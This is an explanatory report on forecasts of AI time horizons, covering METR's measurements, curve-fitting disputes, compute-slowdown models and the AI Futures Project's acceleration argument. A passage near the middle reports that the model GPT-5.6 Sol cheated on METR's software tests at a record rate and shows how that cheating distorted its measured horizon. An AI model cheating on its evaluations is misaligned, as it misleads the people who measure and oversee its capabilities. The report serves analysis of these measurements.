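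Moss then tried four curves for how the ability of leading models changes over time. Ability here corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the first curve, a straight line, means that the horizon grows exponentially at a constant rate. A quadratic gives accelerating growth, a power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating curve rises to a ceiling. On METR's newer task set, all four predicted left-out results about equally well, and their probabilities were almost equally well calibrated.

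Their forecasts differ widely. The table gives the mean predicted dates for the 50% horizon to reach two thresholds, one month and 125 years of human work, with 95% intervals. Moss takes the longer threshold from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as a possible mark of fully automated coding.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
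| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves without a ceiling reach the shorter threshold within ten months of each other and the longer one within about two and a half years. The saturating curve almost never reaches either, but the data are not clear evidence against it. Moss warns that all the uncertainty intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's human completion times as exact.

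Moss concludes that the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth, at least in the power-law model. The exponent in that model allows growth to be either faster or slower than exponential, and faster growth fitted the data better. Moss's saturating curve can also fit well because it is S-shaped in ability, so on a logarithmic chart it steepens before it flattens. It can match the recent acceleration and still level off later, whereas a power law has to keep bending in the same direction.

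A member of METR's staff replied that the analysis used only recent models. He expected a constant exponential and a slightly accelerating power law to fit best over the whole period since 2019. Moss refitted the four curves with the older models included, and all four still fit about equally well. The older models added a visible kink to the data, which no single smooth curve follows well. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date and found that the data don't constrain that date.

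The estimates at 80% success are even less certain. Moss argues that tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task. For a task of average difficulty, the 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029 on the constant exponential and in February 2028 on the quadratic. For a randomly chosen task, the dates are October 2030 and January 2029. But a statistician who works with METR built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's estimates were shorter because they combined tasks whose human times had been measured with tasks whose times had only been roughly estimated. The dispute affects the level of the curve much more than its shape.

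### Equal steps on the chart, unequal steps in difficulty

A bend in the time horizon would show that AI progress had slowed only if each doubling of task length added the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve f, shared by all the systems, that converts human time into difficulty:

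log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · f(log₂(t))

To check the result, they fitted their model to some families of tasks and predicted the outcomes on others. Their two versions beat a slightly improved form of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, although much of the gain was for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the corrected horizons fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. The curve f is close to straight except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat.

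The flat stretch exaggerates progress, and a steep stretch would understate it. If AI ability grows at a constant rate, but each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds twice as much difficulty as each doubling below 30 hours, the time horizon would take twice as long to double once AI reached 30-hour tasks. The chart would bend even though AI was improving as fast as before. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relationship found so far between task length and difficulty will hold for new, longer tasks.

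They suggest plotting the ability score α directly when time horizons are doubtful. After rescaling, their ability scores nearly match METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than their corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of ability on its tasks than of the hours those tasks take. If so, the flat stretch distorts its nearly straight line less than it first seems from the criticism.

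But ability scores have no natural unit either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that words such as "exponential" or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. No measure of AI capability has this property, so steady improvement can look like a surge or a plateau depending on the scale.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares how well an exponential and a hyperbola fit the growth in time horizons, penalising the hyperbola for its extra parameter, and shows that the result can depend heavily on how the horizon is defined. For METR's 50% horizon, the two curves were almost tied, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. When the author redefined the horizon as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers, it doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8,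 and the hyperbola received a weight of 0.99. The author cautions that the weights depend heavily on which outliers the analysis includes, and METR considers its human success rates weak because the testers had little incentive to finish long tasks.

### How late a bend becomes visible

Even with a perfect scale, an S-curve would be hard to recognise early. Let h be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at the start, and let L be its ceiling. The logistic formula then simplifies to

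H = h / (1 + h/L)

The S-curve lies below the exponential by a factor of 1 + h/L, where h is the exponential's value and L is the ceiling. The two differ by 10% when the exponential is at a tenth of the ceiling, and by a factor of two only at the inflection point. The table shows this for a ceiling of 100 hours and an initial doubling time of four months.

| Time | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
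| 13 months before the inflection point | 10 hours | 9 hours |
| 8 months before | 25 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 months before | 50 hours | 33 hours |
| At the inflection point | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| 4 months after | 200 hours | 67 hours |
| 8 months after | 400 hours | 80 hours |

METR estimates Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, so the upper end is 3.4 times the estimate. A measurement this imprecise can rule out the exponential only if the exponential is more than 3.4 times as high as the measured horizon. In the example, the gap reaches that size about five months after the inflection point, when the S-curve is at about 70% of its ceiling.

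This calculation assumes that forecasters know the original growth rate exactly, but they have only an estimate. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. After a year, an exponential at the fast end of that range is 2.2 times as high as one at the slow end, which is more than the gap between the curves at the inflection point. A slightly slower exponential could therefore explain the first signs of flattening just as well as a bending curve could.

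Testing more models makes a bend easier to detect, because it would show up in several at once. But METR tests all of them on the same tasks. If its longest tasks happen to be unusually hard, or its estimates of how long they take humans are wrong, every strong model's horizon is off in the same direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. In 83% of cases, a system either succeeded on all its attempts at a task or failed on all of them, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

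### What happens when the tests run out

METR's suite has few tasks hard enough to test the best models. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a human 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The human times for most long tasks are also estimated rather than measured. The statistician who replied to Moss recalled hearing that only about 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time, on tasks that had both.

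This leaves little evidence, as a rough calculation shows. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, doubling the horizon from 16 hours to 32 raises the expected number of successes on five 16-hour tasks from 2.5 to 3.2. On the other 26 tasks of eight hours or more, the expected number rises by about three. A doubling therefore adds only about four expected successes, so a few scoring errors could hide a real doubling or produce a false one.

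Adding long tasks to METR's test suite clearly narrows the uncertainty in its time horizon estimates. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But models improved so fast that Opus 4.6's interval, published a month later, was again very wide.

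A test suite that runs out of hard tasks can hide a plateau. When a model fails too few tasks, as Opus 4.6 did, the estimate of its time horizon depends on extending the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks in the suite. A model with a true horizon of 50 hours could get almost the same results as one with a true horizon of 500 hours, so the test would not detect it if AI progress stopped between those two levels.

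The same suite can also make progress appear to plateau when it hasn't. Some tasks may have faulty scoring or unclear instructions that make them practically impossible. Once models solve everything else, each new one fails on the same few tasks and the measured horizon stops rising. Successive models reported as "at least 16 hours" will also form a flat line if they are plotted at 16 hours. Missing results can have a similar effect, since METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate. The August 2026 copy of its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

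How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. It calculated three horizons from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
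| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The first value is below Claude Mythos Preview's and could be read as a plateau, while the last would be an extraordinary acceleration. The two values are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the attempts removes all the data from several of the long tasks that matter most.

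METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond the existing state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend is reasonable for judging how dangerous one model is, but a result interpreted using the trend is not independent evidence that the trend continues.

The longer tasks in METR's November revision should make a plateau in this kind of work easier to detect. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that requires judgment, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such tasks, but a series of past results would be needed to tell whether that capability is growing more slowly.

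The best recent evidence of slower growth comes from work inside AI companies. Naam reports that on OpenAI's own research tasks, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This record covers only four months at one company, and the slower growth could reflect a gap between tests and real work that has always existed. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but that finding comes from benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the speed-up as 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. To tell a real slowdown from a constant gap between tests and real work, researchers would need to measure the same kind of real work over several years, as METR has done with its software tasks.

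## The case that slower growth in computing will slow AI progress

We might be able to determine when growth in time horizons will slow by looking at what has caused it, but not by looking at past time horizons alone. If time horizons have grown because AI companies keep multiplying their computing power, the doubling time will lengthen once the companies run short of money, chips or electricity.

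### From computing power to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this argument into a model with two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training computing C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A · C)

A company that doubles A by finding a better algorithm gets the same result as from doubling C. F can be any smooth function at this stage. The other equation describes how research improves the algorithms:

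dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here E is the computing that researchers use for experiments, λ sets how much research speeds up with more experiments, and β makes improvements harder to find as A rises.

Dividing this equation by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiments grow faster than ideas become harder to find, this fraction rises, and so does the growth rate of A, until A^β is growing as fast as E^λ. From then on, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment takes only months at computing's current growth rate.

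If training and experimental computing both grow at a rate g, the result is

growth rate of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training computing rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues observe that the time horizon and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. That requires γ to be constant, which makes F a power law, and the horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of computing's. If computing grows half as fast, so does the horizon, and its doubling time becomes twice as long.

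They estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much computing makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. With an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the fixed multiple is about 0.9. Kwa and colleagues' figures for computing and time horizons since GPT-2 imply almost the same number.

In this model, a slowdown in computing slows AI progress in two ways. Companies train smaller models than they otherwise would, and they run fewer experiments, so they find fewer algorithmic improvements. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and computing for the rest. If algorithms kept improving at their present pace, halving the growth of computing would slow the growth in time horizons by 27%, compared with 50% if algorithmic progress slowed too. Much of the disagreement about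 a slowdown is over which figure is closer to the truth.

### A check on two families of models

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models that use the same algorithms but different amounts of computing, from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

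If γ is constant, each family should lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, with the same slope for every family. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well (R² = 0.906) across about four orders of magnitude of computing, although the trend flattened somewhat at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had the least text for its size and used its computing less efficiently. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the R² rose to 0.949.

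The test supports only half of the model. It suggests that more computing used for training lengthens horizons at a fairly steady rate when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't test whether better algorithms depend on computing used for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

Their derivation also assumes that time horizons grew at a constant rate, but METR's series sped up in 2024. In the model, only faster growth in computing could have caused that. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, however, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in 2023. Chip sales are an imperfect guide to the leading companies' research spending, but the speed-up probably came from something the model leaves out, such as the switch to reasoning models.

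### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing costs up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On these projections, OpenAI's computing grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 continues at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. The table compares the results with an extension of the past trend.

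| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

A slowdown lengthens only the doublings that come after it begins, so it delays more distant milestones more. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week, which adds two years to the delay. Horizons at 80% success are four to six times shorter than at 50%, so AI needs another two to two and a half doublings to reach one month at 80%, which adds three more years of delay. These delays imply that each doubling takes roughly one and a half to two years after the slowdown, up from seven months before it.

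The dates also depend heavily on how far AI gets before 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that, at the recent, faster pace, AI would reach a one-month horizon at the end of 2027. That is too early for OpenAI's slowdown to delay it, though the slowdown would still delay longer horizons. Extending the past trend, Whitfill and colleagues put a one-week horizon in about 2028, but AI reached that horizon in 2026 if second-hand reports about GPT-6 Astra are right.

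### Does progress depend only on computing?

The basic model leaves out researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them and assume that a company's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 2.3-fold a year, which would lower the slowdown to about 40%.

Neither calculation allows for AI systems that do research themselves. Such systems could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does, and it would then matter whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to answer this using the spending and hiring of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in those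 years, so the paper measures how far the companies shifted from researchers to computing.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, a company can largely replace one input with the other. If it is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power. They got −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they counted how many experiments close to the size of a leading model the computing was enough to run. They had only 27 yearly observations and, for lack of better figures, assumed that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. They are not sure which way of counting is right.

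The two versions differ over whether researchers can learn what works in large models from small experiments. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, thinks they often can't, because most important improvements seem to work only at large scales. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance computing is not a decisive limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed, noting that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments and might learn to do so better.

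If labour can replace computing, AI might keep speeding up its own research even with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen and say their model holds only until it does. It happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this share is not a probability. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the level this would require.

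The power law could fail too, which would make the delays longer. The Llama and Qwen results flatten slightly at the top, so Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a curve in which γ falls as computing grows. This curve fitted slightly better (R² of 0.972) and raised the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven. With diminishing returns, each milestone requires more computing than the power law predicts, so more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

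### Computing in 2026

Spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Hardware improvements multiply the computing each dollar buys by about 1.4 a year, according to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, so tripling spending in a year buys about 4.2 times the computing. That is within the four- to fivefold annual growth in training computing that Whitfill and colleagues cite for earlier years. OpenAI's figure therefore fits their assumption of no slowdown before 2028 and leaves their forecast roughly unchanged, while Anthropic's figure points to earlier dates. But companies also use a lot of computing to serve customers. If the share used for customers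 is rising, computing for research is growing more slowly than the total.

The supply of chips is a reason to forecast later dates for AI capabilities. If a company's computing grows 4.2-fold a year while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold, the company has to take a rising share of the total. Starting from a tenth of all new chips, it would need all of them after about four and a half years. If the growth of its computing then fell to 2.5-fold a year, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months in Whitfill and colleagues' model, and a four-month one to a little over six.

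Chip production could also speed up. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that there would be enough chips by 2030 for a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. Training runs would have to grow roughly 3.4- to sixfold a year from GPT-4's release to reach that range, so chips alone might not force a slowdown this decade. But demand still exceeds supply, so companies with more money cannot always buy more computing.

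Investors' caution may slow the growth of computing before a shortage of chips does. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, argues that projects costing hundreds of billions of dollars are too risky to fund all at once, so investors will prefer to build in stages and see whether each one pays. Larger projects also take longer to build, which lengthens the time between increases in computing. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. The computing used for training would then grow three to four times more slowly, which in Whitfill and colleagues' model would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to about two years.

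Training text may run short at about the same time. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues expect this to be harder in fields such as biology, where feedback comes from slow and costly experiments. METR's tasks are mostly in software, so a shortage of text would probably affect its chart later than AI's abilities in other fields.

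### Ord's forecast of slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects a slowdown even if companies can keep buying more computing, because it will bring them less progress. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more computing for pretraining. Since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025 that reinforcement learning has become too expensive to scale much further, and that longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer.

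Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1. When the model used 100 times more computing to reason about each problem, its score in a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more computing for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computing for the gain that reasoning gets from 100 times more. Ord roughly estimates that a jump as large as one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning.

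Increasing the computing used for reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because companies had started with so little. Ord estimates that they had already increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. But once reinforcement learning uses as much computing as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Another millionfold increase would take five years of the world's electricity production. Companies can still let models reason for longer, but they pay for that every time someone uses the model.

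Toby Ord dates the "appreciable slowing" to 2027 and later, with perhaps a little in 2026, in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. He adds that METR's horizons might keep rising anyway, since developers can spend more on each attempt and METR's measure takes little account of cost, and that a new method of scaling could appear. His forecast for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of scientific progress is correspondingly broad, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years, according to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*.

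Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (fragments of text) to solve 27% of a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months.

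This shows that new capabilities soon become cheaper, but Ord's forecast is about how fast they arrive. By his estimates, reasoning 1,000 times longer improves a model about as much as one GPT generation. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year and companies use the whole saving for longer reasoning, they can afford that increase every three to four years without raising prices. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each generation took about two years. On these rough numbers, falling costs reduce the slowdown but do not prevent it.

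Epoch AI's other, stronger objection is that Ord's comparison relies on a few points from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and that the returns to reinforcement learning depend on the method. In one set of experiments, a newer method improved more than twice as fast with added computing as a common older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a tiny part of the cost. If later methods are twice as good at OpenAI's scale, most of the disadvantage Ord found disappears.

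*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* points out that developers have twice found a new way to scale and may do so again. Even if they don't, and even if investment stops growing as a share of the economy, it forecasts that better algorithms and chips will provide the equivalent of a tenfold increase in computing every 1.6 years. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of γ, even this optimistic forecast implies that the time horizon would double only about every 13 months, about half the pace since 2019. The forecast also assumes that algorithms would keep improving as fast after investment levels off, but Whitfill and colleagues' model implies that they would improve more slowly.

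### The argument from revenue growth

Computing can keep multiplying only if someone keeps paying for it, so Erdil bases his forecast on revenue. He asks when AI will be able to do all the work that people can do remotely, and estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from such work. If the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, kept growing at a constant exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion a year in seven to eight years. But since early 2023 its revenue had grown linearly, with the annualized figure rising by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate reaching $20 trillion would take centuries.

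Erdil considers both extremes unrealistic and expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.43 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, seven doublings take 26 years, compared with seven years at a constant rate. His median forecast was that remote work would be fully automated about 20 years from April 2025, and he gave a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

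His precedent is the internet. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom ended. Adjusted for inflation, it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Erdil also found that AI companies' revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT's release, although the models had improved dramatically, so all the growth in revenue had come from using more chips.

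The internet is a single case, and it shows how fast an industry's sales can slow rather than how fast its technology improves. A company can also keep raising its computing budget for some years on investors' money. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* quotes OpenAI's argument that stronger models bring in more customers, whose payments fund the next round of computing. The participant notes that this fails if doubling a task's length only doubles its value while more than doubling its computing cost, but suspects that longer tasks may be worth disproportionately more.

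Erdil also assumes that AI research will be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, so AI could not speed up its own progress much until it had transformed the economy. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated first, because it is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and is the work that AI companies know best.

The growth in computing since Erdil wrote does not fit the linear trend. On that trend, the growth rate halves with every doubling, but Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that new chip capacity was still doubling every nine months. That is faster than Nvidia's revenue would have to grow to meet Erdil's seven-to-eight-year extrapolation, though part of the growth in capacity comes from cheaper computing and other chipmakers' sales. The nine-month figure is also an average since 2024, so growth could have been slowing gradually over that period,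 as Erdil expects. According to Forethought, however, he now expects remote work to be automated sooner than he did in 2023.

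## The case that doublings will come faster until something limits them

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to double faster and faster even as growth in computing slows. Later doublings may need less new skill than earlier ones, and AI may do a growing share of the research behind them. Either effect could outweigh the slowdown in computing, at least for some years.

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027. About a year later it reaches superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained the reasoning in *50* (2026), an interview on the podcast AXRP.

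### Why longer tasks may not be much harder

Lifland argues that an AI has to learn many separate skills to get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but few new ones to make the same fivefold step from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. Anything that can work usefully for a century can already plan, divide up a problem, notice its mistakes and change course. These abilities help with almost every long task, and many times within each one, so a small improvement in them has a large effect. Lifland admits that he has not found a formally sound version of this argument.

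He also argues from his expectation that AI will eventually beat the best humans at virtually every task, however long. Such a system would succeed at well over half the tasks of any length, so its 50% time horizon would be infinite. Growth with a constant doubling time never reaches infinity, so if AI gets to that level after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

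In METR's formula, log₂ of the horizon equals α/β, so this happens if β falls towards zero, meaning that success barely declines as tasks get longer. If GPT-5's success rate on one-minute tasks stayed the same but β were half as large, its 137-minute horizon on METR's original tasks would become 137 × 137 minutes, or about 313 hours. Lifland predicts that β will fall this way, but says it may not be falling yet.

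A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a finite system cannot have an infinite horizon. A software engineer spends perhaps ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that reliably completes ten-year tasks is already superhuman, and its horizon could keep growing exponentially from there. Chess programs overtook the best humans long ago and have kept improving at about the same rate.

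The project replied with a toy model in which humans and AI both do better the longer they work, each along a straight line. The AI starts ahead but gains less from each extra hour. Its horizon T is the time at which the human catches up:

T = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

Here a₀ and h₀ are what the AI and the human can do immediately, and a and h are what each gains per hour. If a rises at a steady pace, each halving of the gap h − a takes half as long as the last, and so does each doubling of the horizon. Once a equals h, the human never catches up. The physicist doubted that the lines are straight, because AI's success rate tends to rise with the logarithm of the computing it uses and then level off.

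Random errors could also keep the horizon finite. If an AI has a 1% chance per hour of making a mistake it can't recover from, its 50% horizon is 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, but any error rate above zero keeps it finite.

For the next few years, the timing of the acceleration matters more than whether the horizon ever becomes infinite. The horizon could grow at a constant rate until it reached 1,000 years and only then speed up sharply. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely, but his argument from infinity does not rule it out. The case for acceleration at shorter horizons therefore depends mostly on his first argument, about skills.

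### The parameter d

The AI Futures Project's model expresses the acceleration as a single number, d, which is the factor by which each doubling gets easier or harder. If the first doubling takes a time τ, the second takes dτ, the third takes d²τ, and n doublings together take

τ · (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

If the first doubling takes time τ and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, growth accelerates when d is below 1 and slows when d is above 1. When d is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and n of them take nτ. When d is below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a time of τ/(1 − d). If the first doubling takes four months, that total is 50 months for d = 0.92 but 400 months, or more than 33 years, for d = 0.99, so a very slight acceleration makes little practical difference.

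The model measures τ in factors of ten of effective compute (training computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), not in months, so the number of months a doubling takes depends on how fast effective compute is growing. If that growth rate fell by 8% with each doubling of the horizon, d = 0.92 would produce a constant doubling time in months. Halving the growth rate would cancel the acceleration from about eight doublings. Lifland expects computing and hiring to slow within a few years unless AI has automated a lot of work by then.

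In the first version of the model, Lifland gave accelerating growth a probability of 45%, constant growth 45% and slowing growth 10%. By August 2026, he gave accelerating growth 90%. To choose d, he first estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, then checked what value those estimates implied. He also gave some weight to how well the curve fitted past data. His intuition was that strong acceleration would begin at horizons of weeks to months. In the formula it begins immediately, but he found no equally simple formula that matched his estimates better.

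Changing d can move the forecast by many years. In the table, "automated coder" means an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff, and "superhuman coder" is a similar but more demanding milestone. The dates come from the original model and its successor, *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025).

| Model and settings | Milestone | Accelerating | Constant (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
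| April 2025, median settings | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | September 2028 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings | Automated coder | 2029 | 2034 |
| December 2025, default settings | Superintelligence | July 2034 (d = 0.92) | After 2045 |
| December 2025, settings chosen to match *AI 2027* | Superintelligence | December 2027 (d = 0.85) | November 2034 |

The gap of more than ten years in the third row is specific to those settings. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, gets a gap of five years for the automated coder. He also finds that a constant doubling time of about four months, close to the recent pace, moves the date from 2034 to 2030. In his forecast, the choice between the long-run pace and the recent one matters almost as much as the choice of d.

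The time horizon needed for an automated coder is just as uncertain. Lifland estimates 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo is unsure whether one month at 80% success would be enough or 100 years would be needed. He also notes that the requirement may depend on d. If 100-year tasks are barely harder than ten-year tasks, a given horizon represents less ability than it would on a constant exponential.

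### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the first version of the model gave too much weight to accelerating growth without good theoretical or empirical support, and that many other curves fitted the same data. The model's accelerating curve matched earlier time horizons poorly when extended into the past. The model also implied that AI assistance had once made AI research slower than it would have been without AI.

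That last result came from a programming error. The forecasters estimated that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. Halfway between the two, the program used a factor of 3.06, where Lifland had intended 1.87. Correcting this delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about nine months. Together with other corrections, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrected accelerating curve fitted the past much better, though Lifland called this luck because nobody had checked the fit before publication.

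titotal also noticed that the date of infinity did not depend on the present horizon. The expression τ/(1 − d) does not contain it, so with τ and d fixed, a model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity as soon as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland answered that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to later dates. This is consistent with his argument that difficulty depends on task length, but it means that nobody can set τ and the starting horizon independently.

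Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. Lifland agreed that his case for acceleration had been underdeveloped, and after more thought he decided that he had given acceleration too little weight. In the December 2025 model, full automation of coding nevertheless arrives about three to five years later than in the original, mostly because AI speeds up research less before that point.

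The corrections addressed the model's errors but added no evidence about d. Lifland says his belief in eventual acceleration hardly depends on past data. In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned against reading the recent speed-up in METR's results as a sign that d is below 1, because other benchmarks had also sped up, which the theory doesn't predict. He thought the growth of reinforcement learning was a more likely cause and expected progress to slow again. On titotal's main point, the support for any particular value of d is still largely intuition.

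### A ceiling on the doubling rate

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and d is 0.92, but no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 4, 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1 months, or about 14 months in all. The fifth would take 2.9 months, so the limit applies, and from then on the horizon grows as an ordinary exponential, doubling every three months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year.

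| Horizon reached | Constant four months | d = 0.92, no limit | d = 0.92, three-month limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (one year) | Month 28 | Month 22 | Month 23 |
| 250,000 hours (125 years) | Month 56 | Month 34 | Month 44 |
| Infinite | Never | Month 50 | Never |

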